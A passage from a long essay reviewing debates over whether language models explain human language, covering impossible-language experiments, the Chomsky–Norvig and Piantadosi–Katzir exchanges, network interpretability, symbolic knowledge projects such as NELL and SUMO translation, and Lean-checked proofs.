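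### Languages that no child could learn

If people have an inborn grammar, some languages should be impossible for them. The linguist Tim Hunter told Quanta Magazine in *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* (2025) that it makes no sense to say humans are built to learn certain things without also being built not to learn others. In 2023 Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in the *New York Times* that ChatGPT and similar programs learn possible and impossible languages equally well.

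Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* by altering the English text of the BabyLM challenge. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on each altered language five times, with different starting weights each time, and measured perplexity on 10,000 new sentences. Each group of languages included a control that was English or very close to it.

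| Language | Change to English | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | Highest |
| Fixed shuffle | One arbitrary order for all sentences of the same length | Next highest |
| Local shuffle | A fixed reordering within blocks of 3, 5 or 10 tokens | Lower, and lowest for blocks of 3 |
| Even–odd | Every second token first, then the rest | Close to English |
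| Reversal | All or part of the sentence backwards | Slightly above its control |
| Counting | The verb's ending comes four words or four tokens later | Barely above its control |

English or its near-copy always had the lowest perplexity. Kallini and colleagues attribute this to information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to appear close together. Shuffling separates these words, and a model that predicts one token at a time can use nearby clues more easily. The models were also better at counting four tokens than four words. That bias comes from the designers' choice of units, since people do not hear tokens.

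Random shuffling is a poor test of bias because it makes text harder for any learner to predict. Five different words have 120 possible orders. If only one of them makes sense in English, even a perfect learner would have a perplexity about 2.6 times as high (the fifth root of 120) on the shuffled version. Reversing a sentence, or reordering it by a fixed rule, loses no information, so a perfect learner would do equally well on both versions, and any difference comes from the learner. By this measure, GPT-2 predicts English better than the altered versions, though in several cases only slightly.

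#### Hunter's objection

The four-word delay rule is the most interesting because linguists think no human language counts words like this. In the altered language, *he cleans his very messy bookshelf* becomes *he clean his very messy bookshelf S*, where S stands for the singular ending. In the control, S comes right after *clean*.

Hunter (2025), in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*, points out that the two languages differ in two ways at once. One has a counting rule, and it also separates the ending from the verb. The control has no separation at all, so its advantage may simply reflect that adjacent words are easier to link. What linguists have observed is that languages often link distant words through phrase structure and never by counting. A fair comparison would separate the verb and its ending in both languages:

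- **by counting:** *he clean it with a big S red broom*;
- **by structure:** *he clean it S with a big red broom*, where S follows the object however long it is.

In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, Kallini and Potts (2025) welcome Hunter's pairs as material for further tests. Hunter's objection means that the counting rule is not evidence that GPT-2 has a human-like preference for structure, but it does not affect the results for shuffled and reversed sentences.

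#### The contrary findings

In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) repeated the experiment with nine languages and six alterations. GPT-2 learned the real language more easily than the altered one in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what one would expect by chance. It learned the real language more easily in eight of nine cases when the alteration swapped neighbouring tokens, but in only two of nine when it reversed whole sentences.

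This is a serious problem for any claim that language models reliably prefer human languages. But counting wins gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one, and many of the learning curves almost coincided. One of the alterations only swaps the first and third tokens of each sentence, leaving most of the text unchanged. Ziv and colleagues also split text differently and used different training settings, and they acknowledge that such choices could reverse the results.

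In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, Wang and Ma (2026) found that GPT-2 learned English more easily than reversed English, while an older recurrent network showed little difference. They trained each model only once per language, so the evidence is weak, but the result would fit a bias that comes from the transformer.

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, tested eight newer models on single sentences. The models gave a lower probability to *John was craving a glass of cold laptops* than to the ungrammatical *a glass of water cold*. This confirms that a low probability doesn't prove a sentence is ungrammatical, but it doesn't show that the models lack grammar, because *cold laptops* also changes what the sentence is about.

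Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that GPT-2 struggled only with languages that were random or very complex. They add that the no-free-lunch theorems imply every learner must do badly on some languages, so GPT-2's failures prove nothing. The theorems guarantee that a learner will fail on some languages but don't determine which ones, so a learner could just as well have found English hard and a fixed shuffle easy.

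Futrell and Mahowald, who co-wrote the 2024 study, reply that every altered language in it was harder to learn than English, which is true, although some of the differences were very small. They also argue that a model can be informative without failing on impossible languages, and cite a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real one. Hunter's answer to such cases is that adults may solve an artificial task with abilities other than the ones they use for language. If so, comparing how easily people and models learn a language would not be enough to settle the dispute, because a network may also have several ways of solving a task.

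### The version that survives

A learner without any assumptions cannot generalise, so premise 4 is false as it stands. A weaker version is true: a program can learn a language from text without anyone first *establishing* principles about language. The program needs biases that suit language, but these can be general, such as preferences for nearby clues and compact descriptions, and engineers can find them by trial and error. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer in 2017, showed that the design translated better than older networks, but did not derive it from a theory of English. Models trained to predict every word were already fluent when Ahuja and colleagues proposed their explanation of why such training favours structure.

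This is enough to preserve the contrast Saba needs, because a grammar writer has to state a principle before a program can use it. But his argument leaves out inductive bias, the assumptions built into a model. GPT-3 and Google's n-gram model both learned bottom-up from text, but GPT-3 could do much more, partly because its assumptions suit English far better.

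## Whether a successful language model explains language

Engineers developed the transformer largely by trial and error, without a theory of English, and linguists now argue over whether the finished models provide one. The argument often mixes the aim of building software that uses language well with the aim of explaining how people know and learn a language. A program can achieve the first and contribute nothing to the second, just as a pocket calculator can multiply better than any child without explaining how children learn to multiply.

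### Chomsky's complaint and Norvig's reply

In 2011, at a symposium for MIT's 150th birthday, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked Chomsky about the success of probabilistic models. Chomsky saw some successes and many failures. He objected to a notion of success that he thought was new in the history of science: "It interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data."

In a 2012 interview, which Piantadosi (2024) quotes at length in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, Chomsky imagined closing the physics department and feeding a huge computer endless videotapes of what happens outside the window. He said the computer would predict what happens there next far better than physicists ever could, but would not give anyone the kind of understanding that physicists get from thinking about frictionless planes.

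Peter Norvig answered Chomsky's 2011 remarks in the essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He reads Chomsky as making five claims and replies to each.

| Chomsky's claim, as Norvig reads it | Norvig's reply |
|---|---|
| Engineering success is irrelevant to science | It is evidence, though not proof, that a model has something right |
| Recording linguistic facts is like collecting butterflies, while science looks for principles | Science needs both, and most of it has consisted of gathering facts |
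| Statistical models are incomprehensible | Nobody can read billions of numbers, but one can study where a model fails and how it improves with more data |
| Speakers turn a meaning into a tree and the tree into words, without using probabilities | Listeners have to work out what a speaker probably meant |
| Statistical models cannot learn language, so it must be innate | Learning from frequencies escapes Gold's theorem, and an innate ability need not be specific to language |

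The reply about listeners is good, because anyone who hears "Anna saw the man with the telescope" has to judge which meaning is more likely. The reply about gathering facts is weaker. Norvig looked through current issues of *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel prizes, and judged that every item was more about modelling the world accurately than about insight. He admits that he may be biased. The papers also relied on existing theories, so they don't show that science could do without them.

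Norvig's own examples of the difference between accuracy and insight support Chomsky about as much as they support Norvig. Norvig tested the spelling rule "I before E except after C" on a trillion words of English. "I before E" alone is right 79 per cent of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers this to 75 per cent, because words like *science* and *species* outnumber words like *receive* by almost three to one. A large table of letter sequences would be much more accurate than either rule, but Norvig concedes that it would give no concise insight into how spelling works.

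His other example concerns the nine justices of the US Supreme Court, who all shake hands with one another when they meet. The number of handshakes among *n* justices is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. A table with ten entries, for zero to nine justices, contains the same information. But if Congress added a tenth justice, the formula would still give the answer, 45, while the table would have no entry for it. A language model falls between the two. Like the formula, it can handle new cases, such as *a beautiful five days* when its training text contained no phrase of that kind, but nobody can read the rule from the model.

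Norvig thinks Chomsky's real objection is to what the statistician Leo Breiman called algorithmic modelling. In 2001 Breiman estimated that 98 per cent of statisticians assume a fairly simple process behind their data and estimate its parameters. The other 2 per cent, the algorithmic modellers, look for any function that predicts new data well, however complicated, and don't expect its form to match the process in nature. Breiman defended the minority by arguing that conclusions drawn from a simple model are about the model, and may be wrong about nature if the model fits badly.

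Norvig makes the same criticism of Chomsky's parameters. In 1981 Chomsky proposed a switch that lets Spanish speakers drop the pronoun in *Tengo hambre* ("I'm hungry") and stops English speakers from doing so. But English speakers do say things like *Had lunch at Franky's earlier*. According to Grindrod's *Modelling Language* (2024), the philosopher Gabe Dupre sees good reason to set such sentences aside as learned exceptions, because a grammar that covered them would be far more complex. Physicists also set friction aside, as Norvig notes, but they still count it as part of physics. To follow their example, linguists would need to explain when English speakers drop pronouns, even if the explanation is not part of the core theory.

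### Piantadosi and Katzir

Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at Berkeley, went much further than Norvig in a paper he first circulated in 2023. He argued that language models are themselves theories of language, and better ones than generative linguists have produced. His illustration is a physicist who does not know whether a force *F* weakens with distance *r* or with its square. The physicist can write both possibilities into one formula,

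F = α/r + (1 − α)/r²

and find the value of α that best fits the measurements. If it is close to 0, the force follows the inverse square. Estimating a parameter has then decided between two theories. One can also write the same formula as

F = (α(r − 1) + 1) / log((eʳ)ʳ)

where log is the natural logarithm. The theories are still in there, but they are harder to see. Piantadosi thinks that training a network is a search of this kind through an enormous number of theories, which ends with one written in a very obscure form.

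The comparison is fair up to a point, but the physicist knew in advance which theories the value of α would distinguish. Researchers who train a network have to find out afterwards which theory, if any, the training selected.

Piantadosi argues against Chomsky that language models write grammatical English without being given the principles that generative linguists considered necessary, such as the rule that phrases always have two parts or innate limits on what pronouns can refer to. The models also use probability throughout and do not keep grammar separate from meaning. A version of GPT-2 scored nearly 90 per cent on SyntaxGym, a public collection of grammar tests, while no one seems to have entered a minimalist grammar. The models' success is strong evidence that a learner can master English without those principles, but it does not settle whether children have them.

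Jon Rawski and Lucie Baumont quickly made this objection in a one-page reply, accusing Piantadosi of a logical mistake. Swimming makes people wet, but a wet person may just have had a shower. Similarly, a model that behaves like a person may work in a different way. Piantadosi answered that scientists rarely prove theories by deduction, and that good predictions still make a theory more likely. He is right, but good predictions are only part of the case for a theory. As Rawski and Baumont also pointed out, the first sun-centred theories predicted the planets' movements less accurately than the old earth-centred theory.

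The linguist Roni Katzir replied in 2023 that language models are useful tools but very poor theories of human linguistic cognition. He argued that a model offered as such a theory should learn roughly what a person learns from the same amount of language. One of his tests uses a constraint that John Ross described in 1967. In *the singer that Anna admires and that Ben often talks about*, the singer is missing from both clauses, after *admires* and after *about*. Filling only one of the gaps, as in *the singer that Anna admires and that Ben often talks about the weather*, makes the phrase ungrammatical. English-speaking children know this, but when Katzir gave ChatGPT a similar pair, it chose the ungrammatical version. Four other models that he and his colleagues tested also failed. A larger model that passed would not change his mind if it needed vastly more text than a child.

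Katzir also asks why certain words do not exist. Suppose that *gleeb boys smoke* meant that there are more boys than smokers. To check it, one would have to count smokers who are not boys, whereas with *every*, *some* and *most* it is enough to look at the boys. No known language seems to have a word like *gleeb* in that position, although the meaning is coherent and English can express it with the verb *outnumber*. Katzir sees no reason why *gleeb* should be harder than *most* for a language model to learn. Piantadosi replied that the pattern may follow from more general principles, and that studies of how children learn such words have given mixed results.

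Katzir's third argument relies on the difference between competence, what speakers know, and performance, what they manage to do at a given moment. People stumble over *The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died* but can often work it out given time. GPT-3.5 failed on a similar sentence, and failed again when asked to think longer. The contrast was reasonable in 2023, but many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so extra time can help them too. That doesn't show that their knowledge and memory are divided as they are in people.

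Piantadosi and Katzir are partly addressing different questions. Piantadosi's evidence concerns what a learner without a built-in grammar can achieve, while Katzir's concerns whether people are such learners. Piantadosi expects the gap in training data between models and children to matter less for grammar, because models seem to need most of their text to learn meaning and world knowledge, as the *let alone* experiments also suggest.

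### What kind of thing a language model is

The computational linguist Marco Baroni agrees with Piantadosi that models are theories. He suggests treating an untrained network as a general theory of which grammars are possible, and the same network after training on English as a grammar of English. One objection is that a large enough network can approximate almost anything, much as Ptolemy's astronomy could fit any planetary orbit by adding more circles, so a good fit reveals little. But networks that could all learn English in principle differ greatly in how well they learn it in practice, so a transformer's advantage over older networks is still informative.

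Grindrod, a philosopher at Reading, treats a language model as a stand-in for a public language rather than for a speaker's mind. He uses Chomsky's distinction between an I-language, the knowledge inside one person's head, and an E-language, the shared language of a community. Chomsky considers E-languages too vague to study, since the border between Dutch and German depends on politics as much as on grammar. Grindrod replies that economists study wages in the north of England without an exact definition of the north. On his view, researchers can study an E-language by examining the model, but they still have to come up with the theory themselves.

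Treating the model as a stand-in for public English avoids most of Katzir's objections, because a stand-in need not learn as a child does. But it is unclear whether the model represents English or only its training text. Its success on new text suggests that it represents more than the particular sentences it was trained on. Nissim doubts that these models learn from language as people naturally use it, so the model may still give a distorted picture of English.

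Futrell and Mahowald want to use language models as experimental systems, citing vision research as a precedent. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered brain cells that respond to edges. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a network develops similar edge detectors if it has to represent images accurately with only a few units active at a time. AlexNet, a network trained in 2012 to classify photographs, also developed them. Futrell (2026) concludes that edge detection results from the purpose of vision, the statistics of images and general principles of efficient processing. The networks contributed to this explanation although they do not capture all of human vision.

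Futrell and Mahowald expect something similar for language because of what Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins call the contravariance principle. A harder problem, with many demands to meet at once, has fewer solutions, so a brain and a network that both solve it are more likely to arrive at the same one. Sorting a list of numbers, by contrast, can be done in dozens of ways, so two programs that do it may have little in common. Futrell and Mahowald concede that the evidence for language is not yet as clear as for vision.

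The linguist Philip Resnik doubts that the principle applies, partly because he thinks language breaks down into quite different subproblems. He gives the example of sharks, which find prey by sensing electric fields, and dolphins, which use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from having sharks to examine. The scientists would probably learn a lot about what catching prey requires, but they would have to study dolphins to find out that dolphins use echoes.

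Other linguists think the models have little or nothing to offer. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) argue in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* that the central mystery of language learning is how children learn from so little speech, and that a system trained on thousands of times more does not address it. Futrell and Mahowald associate these three with the view that linguists have as little to gain from language models as ornithologists have from jet engines. Lidz and Howitt argue in *LLMs are not children* that formal theory still better explains both the character of human languages and the course of children's learning.

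Futrell and Mahowald call their position a middle ground and insist that models do not replace linguistic theory. Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz doubt this. The article features Norm, a formal linguist, and Claudette, who builds language software, and they commented that "Claudette is inviting Norm for dinner, and Norm is on the menu."

Generative linguists also disagree about how much of the criticism they deserve. Chesi (2025), in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, accepts part of Piantadosi's case and wants his colleagues to state their theories precisely enough to test them against models on standard data. Hao (2025), in *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success*, blames the field's limited social ambitions instead of a lack of rigour. Ramchand (2025) complains that Chesi never properly defines the generative grammar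 whose end he is discussing. This matters because a specific claim, such as the impossibility of learning English without innate principles, is much easier to refute than a whole approach.

### Real Patterns

If a network has no noun phrases written into it, and perhaps a brain has none either, linguists need to explain in what sense noun phrases exist. Futrell and Mahowald borrow an answer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a pattern is real if it helps people predict and explain, even if it doesn't correspond to any single part of the underlying mechanism.

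A common illustration is the Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One arrangement of five live cells, called a glider, reappears every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. Gliders are not part of the rules, but someone who knows how they move can predict that one will be 100 cells further along the diagonal after 400 steps, provided nothing gets in its way, without applying the rules to each cell 400 times.

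The philosophers Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman object that language does not fit this example well. In the Game of Life, simple rules produce complicated patterns, whereas Futrell and Mahowald describe a messy mechanism with a tidy higher-level theory. Futrell and Mahowald reply that beliefs are a better comparison. Most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese, though few have ever thought about it, and probably no particular group of brain cells stores that belief. Attributing the belief to them still helps predict what they will say if asked.

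This account explains how a hand-built grammar can be true of English without describing the workings of a brain or a network. It also explains why researchers who study language models still use terms like *subject* and *relative clause*, which linguists worked out long before such models existed. But it gives no basis for choosing among several good descriptions. A generative grammar and a list of constructions may predict the same sentences, and both would then count as real. The account also leaves Chomsky's question about the mind open, since many mental mechanisms could produce the same pattern in what people say.

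### Whether a network can be explained

Saba thinks that nobody will ever explain the mechanism of a neural network. In his CACM post, he recalls John McCarthy's warning that even the designers of an AI built by such methods would not understand how it works. If Saba is right, language models could never become explanations in Salmon's bottom-up sense, because nobody could show how their parts produce the result.

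Saba describes explanation as inference in reverse. In his view, explaining a result requires either inverting the computation or having symbols that record how its parts fitted together. His example is a network unit with an output of 0.87. Infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights would give that number, so nobody can tell from the output which one the network used.

The same is true of ordinary arithmetic. The number 21 could come from 3 × (5 + 2), 20 + 1 or many other calculations. Researchers can explain a symbolic program's answer only because the program records its steps, and they can record a network's steps too. Suppose the unit multiplies inputs of 0.7 and 1.5 by weights of 0.6 and 0.3, then adds the products, 0.42 and 0.45, to get 0.87. Setting the second input to zero would lower the output to 0.42. Boguraev and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale when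 they changed part of a model's internal state and the model began to treat a sentence as if it had a missing object. The non-invertibility argument therefore shows that the causes of an output cannot be identified from the output alone, but it does not rule out identifying them by inspecting and altering what led to it.

The record of a network does lack labels. The steps in the symbolic program are labelled "add" and "multiply", but nothing in the network indicates what the 0.45 stands for. This is relevant to Saba's other claim, that a network's knowledge is spread over billions of weights, none of which means anything alone.

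Even if that is correct, the whole may still be explainable. Norvig mentions the gas law, P = NkT/V, where P is the pressure, N the number of molecules, T the temperature, V the volume and k a constant. Doubling the number of molecules in the same volume at the same temperature doubles the pressure, and one can understand why without following any single molecule. Grindrod makes a similar point with a map of an underground railway, which explains how to get across a city whatever colours the lines are printed in. He draws on the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who argues that the real obstacle to learning from a network is a lack of strong evidence that it matches what it is supposed to represent.

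Researchers have also found meaningful parts inside networks. Some neurons, the units that combine many weighted inputs into one output, are understandable on their own. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a team at Anthropic broke down the activity of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, each a pattern of activity across the neurons. Many of the features matched something a person could name, such as legal language, DNA sequences or Hebrew text.

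Saba could reply that he was writing about single weights, and that it takes a whole pattern of neurons to represent legal language. But his claim that these networks also contain no features people can understand now looks wrong.

A list of such features would be a long way from a theory of language. If one of them stood for plural subjects, researchers would still have to discover how the network picks out *keys* as the subject of *The keys to the cabinet are big*, and whether it does so the same way in questions and relative clauses. Some AI researchers expect this to fail for anything as complex as language. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott wrote that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp. Futrell and Mahowald reject that pessimism, though they don't expect the answers to be very clean.

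If researchers succeeded, they would have explained how one network handles English. They would then need to test whether people handle it the same way, and compare many languages to find out why none has a word like *gleeb*.

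## Hand-written knowledge combined with learning from text

Saba would rather replace neural networks than wait for someone to explain how they work. He argues that only the direction of learning mattered. If so, a program that learned from text but stored the results as symbols should do just as well, and people could read what it had learned. He described a procedure for this in 2023 and developed it further in 2024.

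### Building a hierarchy from adjectives

The procedure builds on an idea that the philosopher Fred Sommers published in 1963. People can sensibly call an apple or a cake delicious, but not a Thursday, so apples and cakes must share a category that excludes Thursdays, presumably food. The description only has to make sense, so *delicious apple* counts even if the apple is rotten.

The procedure has four steps:

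1. List some nouns and some properties.
2. For each pair, decide whether one can sensibly say the property of the noun.
3. For each property, collect the set of nouns it applies to.
4. Wherever one set contains another, put the smaller set below the larger one.

Here are four of Saba's properties with five nouns:

| | *old* | *heavy* | *hungry* | *articulate* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *schedule* | yes | no | no | no |
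| *stone* | yes | yes | no | no |
| *car* | yes | yes | no | no |
| *dog* | yes | yes | yes | no |
| *teacher* | yes | yes | yes | yes |

*Articulate* applies only to the teacher, *hungry* to the teacher and the dog, *heavy* to those two plus the stone and the car, and *old* to everything. Each adjective's set contains the one before it, which gives a hierarchy with four levels. Saba calls the levels human, living, physical and entity, but the program has only the sets, so a person has to supply the names. Stones and cars end up on the same level because none of the four properties separates them. Adding *drivable* would give cars their own branch.

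However, people also talk about heavy schedules. If the program accepts this phrase, *heavy* applies to the same five nouns as *old*, and the level for physical things disappears. To keep that level, the program would have to label *heavy schedule* as a metaphor. That requires the information that a schedule is not a physical thing, which is the sort of fact the procedure was supposed to discover.

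Ambiguous words cause a different problem. Suppose we add the noun *crane* and the property *diesel-powered*. A crane can be hungry if it is a bird and diesel-powered if it is a machine. *Hungry* now applies to dogs, teachers and cranes, and *diesel-powered* to cars and cranes. The two sets overlap but neither contains the other, so they do not fit into a tree. Sommers took such an overlap as a sign that one of the words is ambiguous, though it does not show which one. Treating the bird and the machine as separate nouns solves the problem. Separating senses is harder when a noun has several at once. In Saba's example, someone throws away a newspaper because "they fired my favorite columnist", so *newspaper* refers to both the physical copy and the organization that publishes it.

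Saba does use the hierarchy to interpret non-literal language. A waiter might say *The loud omelet wants a beer*. Wanting requires a person, and an omelet is a kind of food. The program therefore looks up the most prominent relation between people and food, which is *eat*, and interprets the sentence to mean that the person eating the omelet wants a beer. In the kitchen, the right relation might be *cook*. So a finished hierarchy can help a program interpret unusual expressions, but these expressions also make the hierarchy harder to build from text.

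### Who did the learning

A person or a program also has to carry out step 2. Saba used GPT-4, asking it for 25 sensible words to fill the gap in a sentence. The published lists include verbs for what people do to a car, a computer and a couch. About half of the car's verbs are also on the computer's list, while the couch's list shares only *assemble* with either. This fits Saba's conclusion that cars are closer to computers than to couches.

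But no list contains all the words of another, so step 4 produces no hierarchy from them. *Sell* and *clean* are on the couch's list and missing from the car's, although people often sell and clean cars. A list of 25 words can show that a verb applies to a noun, but can't rule a verb out. The car's list also includes *innovate*, a verb people rarely apply to cars.

Saba's measure of similarity had a flaw too. Each word on a list gets a weight between 0 and 1 for how typical it is of the noun. The 2023 formula takes the words that two lists share, calculates 1 − |*w*₁ − *w*₂| for each, and averages the results. It ignores the words they don't share, so if the lists for cars and couches had only *assemble* in common, with the same weight, the two would count as perfectly similar in this respect. The 2024 version uses standard measures that avoid this. Saba says in that version that symbolic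 word vectors do better than ordinary ones on a well-known test of word similarity, but he reports no score.

The larger difficulty is that a neural network did the learning from text. The symbols summarise some of GPT-4's answers, so they aren't evidence that a symbolic program would have learned as much by itself.

### The Never-Ending Language Learner

An earlier program collected symbolic knowledge from text without a large language model. Tom Mitchell, who wrote the 1980 report on inductive bias, started the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University in January 2010. It was meant to read the web continuously and get better at reading over time.

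Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, described its first 67 days. They gave NELL a hand-made ontology of 123 categories, such as cities and sports teams, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport. Each came with 10 to 15 examples. NELL then repeated a cycle on 500 million web pages:

1. Find phrases that often occur with known examples. If many known cities follow *mayor of*, that phrase becomes a pattern.
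2. Use the patterns to find new candidates.
3. Look for more candidates in lists and tables on websites, in the spelling of names, and by applying rules to facts already in the knowledge base.
4. Accept a candidate as a *belief* if one of these methods gives it a probability above 0.9 or if several methods propose it, unless it conflicts with an existing belief.
5. Start again with the larger set of examples.

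If *c* patterns pointed to the same candidate, NELL gave it a probability of 1 − 0.5ᶜ. Three patterns give 0.875, which is too low to accept the candidate, and four give 0.94, which is enough. The formula is reasonable if the patterns make mistakes independently, but patterns learned from the same wrong example tend to be wrong together. The *New York Times* reported in 2010 that NELL had classified *Internet cookies* as baked goods. Because people delete both cookies and files, it then classified files as probably baked goods too.

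NELL accepted 242,453 beliefs in those 67 days. Judges checked 100 from each third of the run and found 90 per cent correct in the first, 71 per cent in the second and 57 per cent in the last. That implies about 9,000 wrong beliefs in the first third and 33,000 in the last. This version never removed a belief it had accepted. About 95 per cent of the beliefs only assigned something to a category. The rest stated relations between things, and one of these wrongly listed Dublin Airport as a city in Ireland.

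Later versions of NELL could drop old beliefs and suggest additions to the ontology. By 2018 it had 293 categories, 461 relations and about 120 million beliefs, but only a few million beliefs ever had a high confidence score. In a set of slides, Mitchell described an earlier total of 90 million as "candidate beliefs". NELL appears to have stopped running in the late 2010s.

NELL is close to what Saba recommends, except that people wrote its first categories. It learned from examples, and anyone could read its beliefs and see where they came from. Yet it produced a long and unreliable list of facts, while neural networks trained on similar text learned to write essays and answer questions. This is evidence against Saba's view that the form of the knowledge made no difference, but not decisive evidence, because NELL extracted only the types of fact in its ontology, whereas a language model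 learns from every word, and GPT-3 almost certainly used far more computing power.

### Language models that write logic

More recent projects keep the hand-built knowledge and use language models to extend it or connect it to English. Lenat and Marcus proposed this for Cyc in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). Cyc could check a language model's statements and explain its reasoning, and the model could draft new assertions for Cyc. Lenat and Marcus reported no experiments with a combined system. To check a statement, Cyc would need it translated accurately from English into logic, which Cyc had never done well.

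Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Formal and Natural Language Token Embeddings in Fine-Tuned Models*, trained language models to translate English into the logic of SUMO. *An apple is red*, for example, becomes

`(exists (?C) (and (instance ?C Apple) (attribute ?C Red)))`

or "there is something that is an apple and is red". The translator has to choose from about 20,000 terms, and the right one may not resemble the English. For *The money changes hands*, it is `ChangeOfPossession`. Thompson and colleagues generated about six million training examples by filling sentence templates with SUMO's terms and the matching English words.

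The models kept making errors carried over from English. They put a space after the question mark in `?C`, as in English text, which made every formula invalid until a separate program removed the spaces. They also invented plausible terms, such as `BatAnimal` where SUMO has `BatMammal`. Lenat had complained that words are only labels to a program, but Thompson and colleagues had the opposite problem, and solved much of it by replacing the terms with meaningless labels during training. `Historian`, for example, became AJOFN, and a program changed it back afterwards.

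The table gives the results for Flan-T5, one of the two models, on 100 varied test sentences and 100 random sentences from policy documents.

| | English-like terms | Meaningless labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test sentences: valid syntax | 72% | 93% |
| Test sentences: valid syntax and only real terms | 8% | 70% |
| Policy documents: valid syntax | 58% | 85% |
| Policy documents: valid syntax and only real terms | 4% | 62% |

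These figures do not measure whether the formulas mean the same as the sentences. A formula about a green pear would count as a correct translation of *An apple is red*. Even the formula that Thompson and colleagues print for *The historian is not awake right now* is, strictly read, wrong, because it denies that any historian is awake. Flan-T5 is also several years old and small by current standards, so newer models may well do better. The SUMO project released a training corpus for such translation in March 2026 and its own theorem prover in July, according to its *What's New* page.

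A group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute uses a language model to add to hand-built knowledge. Its system, OntoAgent, has an ontology of about 9,000 concepts, which took three decades to build, and a dictionary of about 30,000 word senses. In the dictionary's entry for *bake*, the thing baked is a baked good. If *strudel* is missing from the dictionary, the system can use this entry to infer roughly what a strudel is from the sentence *He baked a strudel for dessert*.

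Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, gave the system a short text about replacing a fuse on a ship. It flagged six unknown words, two missing senses and the compound *power panel*. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 then wrote an entry for each, using the ontology, the dictionary and 1,780 sentences whose meanings people had checked. For *holder*, Claude chose the existing concept of a container and added that it is used for holding things. The system had interpreted *power panel* as a board used in construction, which belongs in buildings, not on ships. Claude instead defined it as a new kind of device that contains circuit breakers, has a door and distributes electricity.

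All nine entries and both new concepts passed an automatic check against the ontology. The check can establish that a circuit breaker is a physical object and may therefore be part of a device, but not that an entry is true. For example, Claude linked *fuse* to the concept of a circuit breaker, with some added constraints. The two do similar jobs, but a fuse must be replaced rather than reset, and the text was about replacing one. Nirenburg and colleagues call the experiment a first test of viability. They have not measured accuracy or savings on a larger scale, or tried metaphorical language.

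### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal mathematics is a much stronger case for combining the two. Lean is a formal language for mathematics, with a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier results. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one can write the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b* and their sum as 2(*a* + *b*). If a language model writes the sum as 2*ab*, Lean rejects the step and the model can try again. Readers can rely on a proof that Lean accepts without trusting the model or understanding how it found the proof.

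*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes a major result of this kind. The result concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*". Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. The exponential time hypothesis, from 1999, was the conjecture that no algorithm could do fundamentally better, and that every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some constant *c* above zero.

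In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the hypothesis is false. Apart from less important factors, its algorithm takes

2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)))

steps, where O stands for "at most a constant times". What matters is log log *n* / √(log *n*), which takes the place of *c*. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when *n* is 2¹⁶, 0.5 when *n* is 2²⁵⁶, and about 0.02 when *n* is 2 to the power of a million. It eventually falls below any constant, however small, which is what the hypothesis ruled out. OpenAI also released a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

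People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. If someone had defined 3-SAT wrongly, Lean would have accepted a valid proof about a different problem. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the statement the day after the announcement and found it correct. He also calculated that the algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store, so the theorem is true but will not speed up anyone's software. A proof that Lean accepts can also be hard to follow. Two researchers soon posted simpler versions, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported another a month later.

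Lean proofs used to have the same drawback as Cyc, because people had to write everything by hand. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, says the work was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. Now that language models can do much of this work, mathematicians have begun to rely on Lean. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

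The symbolic form clearly matters here, since Lean can check a written proof but not the weights of the network that produced it. Lean also checks proofs top-down, from principles that someone stated in advance, and this works because mathematicians agree on those principles. A few reject some of the usual axioms, but even they can agree on which theorems follow from which axioms.

Common sense has no such rules. Cyc has a rule that whoever owns a thing also owns its parts. If an airline owns an aircraft but leases its engines, a checker using this rule would accept a valid argument for the false conclusion that the airline owns the engines. Translation is also more work. In mathematics, a person can check one formal statement and leave thousands of lines of proof to the computer, whereas a program that reasons about ordinary text needs a correct translation of every sentence it uses.
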